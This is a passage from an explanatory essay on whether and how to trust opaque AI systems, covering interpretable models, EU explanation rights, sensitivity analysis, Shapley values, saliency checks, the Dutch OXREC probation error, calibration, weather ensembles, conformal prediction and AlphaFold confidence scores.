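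A track record therefore justifies relying on a system for cases like those in the record, as long as someone keeps checking that new cases still resemble the old ones. KataGo's evaluation of move 37 is still worth trusting, because the move came too early for a large ring to matter. Players who study ordinary games with the program can trust it too. A track record justifies much less reliance when someone gains by making the system fail, as with spam filters and fraud detection. No track record, however long, can show that a system is free of serious faults. A proof checked in Lean doesn't have this limitation, because the check applies to every case the theorem covers.

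The Go results don't carry over directly to medicine, because patients' retinas aren't designed to fool a network. Hospitals face a milder problem, in which w grows as patients, equipment and treatments change. They can keep it under control by testing a system locally and repeating the tests, but only if they eventually learn which diagnoses were right.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build models people can read from the start when the stakes are high. Rudin's reason is that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards can't match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation will therefore sometimes be wrong, and users won't know when.

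This would be a costly rule if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must suffer. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On records from Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. It predicts another arrest for:

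- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The readable pneumonia model is a second example. Both cases show that developers shouldn't assume an opaque model is better before trying a simple one.

The COMPAS result is less impressive than it sounds, because both methods are wrong about a third of the time. If an arrest depends mostly on things nobody recorded, a complicated model has little extra information to use, so a simple one can easily match it.

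In images, sound and text, single inputs mean very little, and the evidence for readable models is weaker. Rudin describes networks that recognise a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored examples. A person can see which examples the network used, but can't read the arithmetic that determines whether two parts look alike. Networks also predicted sex from the retina much better than features that doctors can name, although the studies used different patients.

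Go also looks like a bad candidate for a readable model, because people tried for a long time to hand-write good rules for judging positions and failed. Its positions have exact values, so chance doesn't limit how much a more detailed model can gain. This isn't proof, since few have tried to train a strong Go program that people can read. A weaker but readable program would also have little use at a tournament, where the result doesn't affect anyone's health.

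Rudin's rule covers only high-stakes decisions, so it doesn't apply to Go, but medical images might be an exception. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says it is unclear whether anyone ever needs an opaque model for a high-stakes decision, which goes further than the evidence allows. It gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's secret model. According to Rudin, that model rated the air as good while other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Secrecy may have been as much to blame as complexity, and people noticed the error by comparing the model's rating with conditions around them.

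Her demand is still reasonable as a burden of proof. A developer who wants to use an opaque model for bail, loans or treatment should first build the best readable model they can and show how much less accurate it is than the opaque one.

### Reasons owed to the people affected

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) distinguish being justified in believing something from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants. The lender then has good reason to believe the model's output, but that accuracy doesn't help a woman who has been refused a loan show that she is among the other 5%. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss the related worry that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

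The argument for owing people reasons is that they should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them. They can't do so effectively unless they know what a decision was based on, and they can't learn that from a figure for average accuracy. So whoever makes the decision owes them an explanation, even if the system is more accurate than a person would be.

European law already reflects much of this argument. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency had told her only that it gave equal weight to certain facts about her, and had sent her a score indicating very good credit,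 which seemed to contradict the assessment.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert thought it should also provide a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was accurate.

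On 27 February 2025, the EU court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and understandable form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

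The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and simple enough for a person to follow, which is hard to achieve for a large network. But the court suggested that national judges could accept a less demanding kind of explanation, one that says how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can work this out by changing the inputs and running its model again, without understanding how the model works inside. Someone who learns that her score would have been high enough if she had lived at her address for two more years can check whether the agency has the right address history, and can object if the rule seems unfair.

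Such an answer might still leave out other factors that mattered, and an applicant has no easy way to check it. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. The court held that they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a judge, who decides how much the applicant may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret.

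This right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA counts even a score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The right would probably not cover a decision by a doctor who weighs a network's output against other evidence.

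Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions, where an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring, hiring and education. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That is less than the GDPR ruling requires, since an organisation could describe the system's role without explaining how the system works. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

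The AI Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The December date covers listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But the article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, so it is safer to assume that people can't rely on it until 2 December 2027.

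## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs change the answer

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions change. A credit agency does a simple form of it when it changes an applicant's data and runs its model again. The method doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works on both a ten-line formula and a network with billions of parameters. Engineers and climate scientists have long used it to find which uncertain numbers in a simulation affect the result most.

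### Changing one input at a time

Local sensitivity describes how a model responds near one particular case. For a model Y = f(X₁, …, X_k), the local sensitivity to input j is the derivative ∂f/∂x_j, the change in the output per unit change in that input while the others stay fixed. Changing the input slightly and rerunning the model gives an estimate. Doing this for every input takes k + 1 runs, including one for the starting point.

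Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a neural network's parameters in training, can also give the derivatives of the output with respect to all the inputs in one pass, working backwards through each layer. Weather forecasters have long done much the same with adjoint models, programs that trace a forecast's result back to its starting conditions. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), forecasters use these programs to find where errors grow and to decide where extra observations would help most.

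A learned weather model could forecast well and still respond to the wrong inputs. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing the derivatives of learned models with those from the adjoint of a physical model. It also warns that such derivatives describe the response around one state and are not a complete causal account. The check requires trusted equations, which nobody has for judging a Go position or telling a patient's sex from a retinal image.

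### Changing everything at once

Global sensitivity covers the whole range of cases. The analyst gives every input a probability distribution, varies all the inputs together, and asks how much of the variation in the output comes from each. The usual measures take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol', whose work Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, review after his death. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, define two of them for independent inputs:

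S_j = V( E(Y | X_j) ) / V(Y)

T_j = E( V(Y | X_~j) ) / V(Y)

E is an average, V is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and X_~j stands for every input except X_j. To find the first-order index S_j, we hold X_j at some value, average Y over all the other inputs, and measure how much that average varies as X_j changes. S_j is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if we fixed X_j. To find the total index T_j, we hold every input except X_j fixed and measure how much Y still varies. T_j is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs exactly.

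S_j measures what an input does alone, while T_j also includes its interactions with other inputs. If the two are equal for every input, the model simply adds up separate effects. With three inputs, the whole variance splits like this:

1 = S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₂₃ + S₁₂₃

T₁ is the sum of the four terms whose subscripts include 1. With k inputs there are 2^k − 1 terms, so analysts usually report only S_j and T_j.

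*Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) traces this way of splitting a function back to 1948 and notes that machine-learning researchers use it under other names, often without knowing its origin. The readable pneumonia model by Caruana's team has the same structure, but each of its terms involves at most two inputs.

### A product that the simple test misses

In the model Y = A + B × C, suppose A, B and C are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. When all three are zero, Y = 0. Raising A to 1 raises Y to 1, but raising only B or only C leaves Y at 0, because the other is still 0. The derivatives ∂Y/∂B = C and ∂Y/∂C = B are also zero at this starting point. Someone who changed one input at a time from there would conclude that B and C don't matter.

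The indices give a different result. A has variance 1, and so does B × C, because the variance of a product of independent inputs with mean 0 is the product of their variances. The variance of Y is therefore 2.

| Input | Effect of raising it from 0 to 1 alone | First-order index S | Total index T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If we know only B, our best guess for Y is still 0 because C is zero on average, so B's first-order index is 0. But if we know A and C, changes in B still give Y a variance of C². This averages 1, which is half the total variance, so B's total index is 0.5. The total indices add up to 1.5 because the interaction between B and C is counted in both of their indices.

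The simple test misses the interaction because B's effect is proportional to C, and the test never moves C away from zero while it moves B. Starting from C = 1, it would have found an effect of 1, and from C = −1 an effect of −1. Averaging over many starting points doesn't help, since these effects cancel. The total index gets around this by squaring them. To estimate the top half of T_j, a computer calculates

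(1 / 2N) Σ [ f(a_i) − f(a_i with a new value of X_j) ]²

where a₁ to a_N are random combinations of inputs. So the total index is the one-at-a-time test after all, repeated from N random starting points with the differences squared.

Testing one input at a time from a single starting point covers even less of the possible combinations when there are more inputs. Suppose each of ten inputs can vary over a fixed range and starts in the middle. The possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube. Every combination the test can reach lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25% of it. Lo Piano and colleagues call this kind of test perfunctory and say most applications still use it.

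The indices have limits too. In the earlier example of ten switches and a lamp that is on when an odd number of them is up, every switch has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. We can tell from these numbers that each switch matters only in combination with others, but not that the rule is about odd numbers.

### 363,000 Go boards

To estimate both indices for every input, a computer draws two tables, each with N random combinations of input values. For each input, it then copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) reports that this design takes N(k + 2) runs of the model, where k is the number of inputs. Estimating only the total indices takes N(k + 1) runs.

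A Go board has 361 points, so with N = 1,000 the full set takes 363,000 runs. AlphaGo's policy network uses 1.4 billion multiplications per position, so running it that many times would take about 5 × 10^14 multiplications, which a processor that does ten trillion a second would finish in under a minute. The whole program, with a five-second search for each position, would take three weeks.

But the calculation varies the points independently. If a computer fills each point at random with a black stone, a white stone or nothing, there are about 1.7 × 10^172 possible boards, and only about 2.1 × 10^170 of them are legal. The other 99% contain at least one group of stones with no empty point next to it, which the rules require players to remove. Most of the legal boards look nothing like what two players would produce, so the indices would describe how the network responds to boards that never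 occur.

Sampling real positions would avoid the nonsense boards, but it would also break the formulas' assumption that the inputs are independent. A single index for each point, averaged over positions, isn't very informative in Go anyway. A stone on a given point can determine whether a large group lives, and so reverse the result of the game, but change nothing in another position.

A more sensible test starts from a real position and changes very little. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) describes a search for positions in which adding one or two stones changes a program's play but doesn't affect the outcome of the game. In one example, two added stones make KataGo, running 50 simulations, switch its best move from E1 to E11, on the other half of the board. KataGo might still win from there, and a longer search might correct the choice. But the test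 shows, without anyone having to read the network, that the program's choice can depend on something it should ignore.

### Counterfactuals and Shapley values

People affected by a decision usually care about one case, their own. A counterfactual explanation tells them a small change to their data that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A computer can look for one by choosing new data x′ to minimise

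λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, y′ is the result they want, d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets how strongly the search insists on the new result. Finding the very smallest change can be impractical for a neural network, as Barceló's team proved, so in practice the search settles for one that is small enough.

Somebody has to choose d, because the model doesn't determine whether two more years at an address is a bigger change than €2,000 more in income. A different choice produces different advice. A counterfactual can also be true but useless. KataGo would have played elsewhere if two meaningless stones had been on the board, but knowing that doesn't help anyone understand its move.

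Shapley values divide a single prediction among the inputs. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players, and SHAP is a popular method for applying them to learned models. *Curtain grouting volume prediction using a Bayesian-optimized stacking ensemble model*, an engineering paper on pumping grout into the ground, gives the usual formula:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] · [ f_{S∪{j}}(x) − f_S(x) ]

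The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j, and f_S(x) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S, usually an average over possible values of the rest. This is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, recording how much each one changes the prediction, and averaging over all possible orders.

For Y = A + B × C with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the prediction is 7. A always adds 1. B adds nothing if it is set before C, because C averages zero, and adds 6 if it is set after C, so its share is the average, 3. C also gets 3, and the shares add up to 7. Shapley values therefore reflect the interaction that the simple test missed.

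The importance scores also depend on what the analyst counts as average. If C averaged 1 instead of 0, B would score 4 and C would score 2 for the same case and prediction. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* warns about this dependence on background data. It adds that importance can shift between inputs that rise and fall together, so a ranking may look more certain than it is.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a further problem, caused by variables called suppressors. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus an electrical hum, and another records only the hum. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first. The second sensor has no statistical link to the signal, yet Shapley values, gradients and counterfactuals all rate it as important. That is correct for someone checking the model, which does use the second sensor, but a scientist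 would be wrong to conclude that the hum and the signal are related. The same caution applies to learning about retinas from a network that analyzes retinal images.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

Saliency maps are heat maps like those in the retina studies. The simplest kind shows the derivative for each pixel, and others modify the derivative to make the picture clearer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether such maps depend on the network at all.

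One test replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change once that learning is gone. The second test trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

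Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses derivatives at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back, and its combination with GradCAM, called Guided GradCAM, both failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the team randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Pixels changed almost immediately between counting for and against the answer, but a viewer could still make out the bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers.

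The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the network at all. This matters for the retina studies because the optic disc and the blood vessels are among the most sharply outlined features in a retinal photograph. Doctors who agree that a map highlights them have learned little about the network unless the mapping method depends on it. The grey squares that Dieck's team used are safer evidence because they test the network directly.

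*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original failures may therefore be partly due to using pictures with a single obvious object, for which almost any reasonable map would look the same. Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change along with the network and still misdescribe what the network does.

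### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Even a method that passes such tests may be unable to answer the question people have in mind. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a large family of methods, in a paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average or baseline prediction.
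- The method is linear, so if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.
- The models are flexible enough to bend near one case and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one input. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure alone and puts this patient 10 points above average. Completeness requires the attribution to be +10, whatever the shape of the curve. Now suppose two such models have the same average and give this patient the same score, but near the patient's reading, one predicts a higher risk as pressure rises and the other a lower risk. Their attributions are identical, so a rule that uses only the attribution to guess the direction will answer "rising" with the same probability q for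 both. It is right with probability q for one model and 1 − q for the other, so it can't do better than a coin toss on the pair. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up many such curves, one for each input.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail in this way, but not that they always do. If we know that a model is linear, the attribution for an input is the slope times the input's distance from its average, so we can recover the slope. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they aren't complete.

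Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether the predicted risk rises with blood pressure, we raise the blood pressure in the input and see whether the prediction rises. An applicant who wants to know whether a longer stay at her address would have helped should ask the credit agency to rerun the model with a longer stay, which will tell her more than a list of Shapley values.

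### Auditing the assumptions

Every sensitivity analysis depends on the analyst's choices, and *Sensitivity auditing* lists several: which inputs to treat as uncertain, what ranges and distributions to give them, and which method to use. In the worked example, moving the mean of C from 0 to 1 raises B's total index from 0.5 to 0.67 and lowers C's to 0.33, without any change to the formula for Y. Saltelli and Lachi (2025) describe how apparently minor modelling choices led to large differences in results. Picking one of several models that fit equally well is one such modelling choice.

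Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) for models that influence public decisions. The audit varies the modeller's assumptions as well as the inputs. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) says the audit should also cover "motivation, power relations, hidden assumptions and normative frameworks". One rule is to check whether the mathematics clarifies an issue or hides it. Another is to find the sensitive assumptions before they cause problems. The 2012 paper also recommends that people outside the modelling team take part, using what they know about the matter.

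These rules cover problems that no index can measure, such as a model built to answer the wrong question. But two auditors could follow all of them and still disagree, because no formula determines how far a sponsor's interests shaped a model.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adapts the approach to language models used for decisions such as screening job applicants. The auditor writes down what the model should and shouldn't do, where an employer will use it, and whom it affects. The auditor then changes the model's internal activations with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that strengthen or weaken a concept. The effect is scored on a graded scale instead of pass or fail. This avoids rewriting every résumé, but the auditor has to make sure a vector changes only the intended concept.

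### Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service

A Dutch case from February 2026 shows what checking assumptions can change. Probation officers, who advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders, have used a model called OXREC since 2018 to predict who will reoffend. Its inputs include age, gender, substance use, income and neighbourhood (NL Times, 2026). OXREC is a statistical tool developed from the records of Swedish prisoners, and it is far smaller than a neural network.

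The justice inspectorate, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, examined OXREC in what it calls its first investigation of algorithms. It looked at much more than the inputs, as sensitivity auditing does, though it did not use that term. Its report, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that the software's formulas for prisoners and suspects had been mixed up from the start and that the software also contained wrong figures. The inspectorate calculated that this led to a wrong assessment of risk in about a quarter of the recommendations. The probation service used OXREC about 44,000 times a year, so at that rate about 11,000 assessments a year were wrong. Most of the errors made the risk look too low, especially for drug users and people with serious mental illness.

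Changing one person's data and watching the score would probably not have revealed the swap, because a formula meant for a different group can still respond believably to drug use or age. The inspectors had to question which formula the software was using. They also questioned the data, which were badly out of date and came from a different population, and the instructions to staff, who had been told that their own judgement was as reliable as "flipping a coin".

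Seena Fazel, one of OXREC's developers, told NL Times that the errors came from how the local system implemented the model, and that the original developers had no part in that. This is a fair defence of the original formulas, but it doesn't address the criticism that the data were old and came from Sweden.

The inputs for neighbourhood and income also raised concerns about discrimination. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 about the use of postcodes, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The government said in written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that OXREC does not use race or ethnicity directly. It accepted that the two inputs might lead to indirect discrimination, which can be lawful under strict conditions, and said the probation service was looking into it.

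The probation service stopped using OXREC. The inspectorate told it to correct the faults or shut the model down, to train its algorithms on new data, and to report on progress every six months. Nobody knows how many decisions the wrong scores affected, because the inspectorate did not investigate how often officers and judges followed them. The service's director, quoted by DutchNews.nl, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

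## Telling decision-makers how uncertain a result is

A probation officer who reads that a suspect has a 30% chance of reoffending can't tell from the number where the uncertainty comes from. Some of it is chance, because whether people reoffend depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as losing a job. Some comes from limited data, since the developers might have got 25% or 35% from different records. The model may also not fit this suspect at all, as when the OXREC software applied a formula meant for other people.

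The 30% expresses chance, and a range around it, such as 25–35%, can express the limits of the data. Neither covers the possibility that the model is wrong for this case, because both calculations assume that it fits.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) use a statistic about the past to distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to limited knowledge. In early 2019, British unemployment was an estimated 119,000 lower than a year before, give or take 96,000. The true change is already fixed, but statisticians estimate it from a sample, so a larger sample would narrow the range. But more data can't remove chance from a forecast, and more data of the same kind can't show that a model suits people whom the data leave out.

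### Calibration

A forecaster, human or machine, is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p

Here f(X) is the stated probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It should rain, for example, on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. An invented record of 430 forecasts shows how to check this:

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Share with rain |
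|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| 30% | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| 60% | 80 | 45 | 56% |
| 90% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

The forecasts up to 60% are fine, but the 90% forecasts are overconfident. If the chance of rain had really been 90% on each of those 50 days, so few wet days would occur only about once in 3,500 tries.

Suppose cancelling an outdoor concert costs €80,000 and going ahead in the rain costs €100,000. The organiser should cancel only if the chance of rain is above 80%. She would cancel on a forecast of 90%, but going by the record, the real chance is nearer 72%, so she would lose less on average by going ahead.

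Calibration isn't enough by itself. It rained on 31% of the 430 days, so someone who forecast 31% every day would be calibrated but no help to the organiser.

Neural networks often give badly calibrated probabilities. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had this problem with a network that classified reviews as positive or negative. They corrected it with isotonic regression, which uses held-out cases to replace each score with the share of similarly scored cases that the network got right. The method never gives a higher score a lower probability. It requires cases with known answers, but people can use it without knowing how the network works.

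### Running a forecast fifty times

An ensemble is a group of predictions of the same thing that come from slightly different models or starting points. If 40 of 50 predictions show rain in Rome on Friday, the estimated chance of rain is 80%. This method works even when nobody can understand the model, because it uses only the outputs.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned ensemble called AIFS ENS into daily operation on 1 July 2025. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe it as a network with 229 million parameters that learned from weather going back to 1979. It calculates the weather a few hours ahead, then starts the next step from that result. The 50 main runs start from slightly different estimates of the current weather, and the network adds random noise to its calculations, so the runs diverge.

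Earlier machine-learned weather models were poor at showing how uncertain a forecast was because they were trained to minimise the average squared error. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the single forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak blur across both paths. Blurred forecasts resemble each other, so an ensemble of them looks more certain than it should.

AIFS ENS trained on a different penalty, the continuous ranked probability score. In a simple version for two runs, x₁ and x₂, and the actual outcome y, it is

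½( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| ) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The penalty is zero if the outcome lies between the two runs, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer run. Two identical blurred forecasts are penalized unless they are exactly right. Spreading the runs very widely doesn't help either, because both will often land on the same side of the outcome, and then even the nearer one is far off.

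In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread of the runs should on average match the error of their mean. Lang and Magnusson report that the spread of AIFS ENS is too wide for several variables. AIFS ENS uses the varied starting points of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which makes larger errors and so needs more variation. Anyone who relies on the spread for those variables will think the forecast is less certain than it is.

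Developers can also build an ensemble by training the same network several times, as D'Amour's team did with its 50 image classifiers. Disagreement among the networks means the training data didn't determine the answer. But networks that agree may share a fault, as those trained on the pneumonia records probably would have.

### How good the learned forecasts are

Weather is an unusually good test of a system whose workings nobody can follow, because forecasters find out within days whether they were right. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, compares ECMWF's learned forecasts with its physics-based ones. For most variables, the learned forecasts' errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. Their rain forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning.

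The average hides some important exceptions. The learned models predict the position of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model, but they make the storms too weak. They also use a 31 km grid, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, which ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls indispensable for fine detail. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak, AIFS ENS by more.

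The evidence on forecasts of wind near the ground conflicts. Lang and Magnusson found that the physics-based ensemble was better when they compared forecasts with weather-station measurements, while ECMWF's advisory committee later noted that the learned system performed better, especially over Europe. They may have looked at different versions, regions or months.

American results are similar. *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, from the US weather agency NOAA, reports that the agency's learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by about a day. Combining 31 learned runs with 31 physics-based runs gives better forecasts than either group alone, probably because the two kinds of model make different mistakes.

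The National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2025* found that the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble predicted storm tracks slightly better than the official forecasts at short range. The official forecasts were more accurate than their five-year average. In September 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* reported that DeepMind's model was ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, though the season wasn't over. According to the National Weather Service, the hurricane centre and its partners tested such models before using any for operational decisions.

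Despite its good record, AIFS ENS did worse when its inputs changed. It takes its starting conditions from ECMWF's physics-based model, and the learned ensemble did worse on data from a new version of that model that ECMWF was preparing. ECMWF therefore trained a second version of AIFS ENS partly on data from the new model and switched both systems over on the same day, 12 May 2026. It could do this because it knew the change was coming, whereas a hospital that uses a learned system may not notice that its patients have changed.

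### A guarantee from 99 past cases

Split conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into ranges that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a network predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose records played no part in training, notes how many days each prediction was off, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, the threshold is the error in position

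⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of past cases, α is the share of misses the hospital will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest error is 2.5 days and the network predicts a stay of six days for a new patient, the hospital reports a range of 3.5 to 8.5 days.

This works because, if the new patient is like the other 99, her error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it can't exceed the threshold. Ties can only raise this chance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general proof. The method also works for diagnoses, where it gives a list of possible illnesses instead of a range.

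The number of past cases limits how high a target the hospital can meet with a useful range. For a target of 99.5%, the formula gives position 100 on a list of only 99 errors, so the hospital would have to report a range that includes every possible length of stay.

The guarantee doesn't require the model to be correct, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. A useless network just produces very wide ranges. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the key assumption that the cases are exchangeable. Their order carries no information, so any of the 100 patients could just as well have been the new one.

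Suppose the hospital starts admitting more complicated patients and the network's errors double in size. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a range of 2.5 days either side of the prediction will contain the actual stay for only about 59% of patients. The hospital would still be reporting 90%, and could discover the problem only by comparing its ranges with how long patients actually stayed.

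Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all patients. The ranges could be right for 95% of 900 routine patients but only 45% of 100 patients with a rare disease. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give useful ranges with a guarantee for every kind of case unless it makes further assumptions about the data. A hospital can set a separate threshold for a group chosen in advance, but a 90% target requires at least nine past cases from that group, and with only nine the range may be very wide.

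### AlphaFold's confidence scores

A network can also learn to predict its own errors. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Fold or flop* reports that AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures, far too many to check by experiment. AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid in a structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called the pLDDT.

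The score predicts how well the residue would do on an existing test, the LDDT, which compares a predicted structure with the true one. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains the calculation. The test takes the true distances from the residue to everything within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and finds the share that the predicted structure gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. It then averages the four shares, so a residue with shares of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% scores 77.5. AlphaFold learned to predict this result by training on proteins whose structures were known from experiments.

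By convention, a score of 90 or more counts as very high confidence and one below 50 as very low. But a score of 90 doesn't mean the residue has a 90% chance of being in the right place.

AlphaFold's per-residue confidence score also doesn't measure whether the overall shape is right. Many proteins consist of several compact parts called domains. AlphaFold may predict each domain well but put them at the wrong angle to each other, and every residue could still have a high score. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* therefore recommends using the score only within a single domain. A chemist who wants a drug to fit between two domains needs a different measure, the predicted aligned error, which AlphaFold also provides.

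A low AlphaFold confidence score can mean that the model failed on a region with a definite shape, or that the region has no fixed shape and so no single right answer. The score therefore mixes the model's limits with variation in the protein itself.

Some researchers use AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, to measure how flexible a protein is, though this use is disputed. *Reliable protein–protein docking with AlphaFold, Rosetta, and replica exchange* compares the scores with how far residues move when proteins bind to each other, and presents the score as a predictor of flexibility. *Integrating AlphaFold pLDDT Scores into CABS-flex for enhanced protein flexibility simulations* says the two are generally related, but that a region with a high score isn't always rigid. AlphaFold learned to predict its accuracy, not movement, so it is safer to treat a low score as a reason to look for flexibility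 than as a measurement of it.

### What ranges and words do to trust

Experts often leave out uncertainty because they fear that stating it will make people trust them less. To test whether it does, van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

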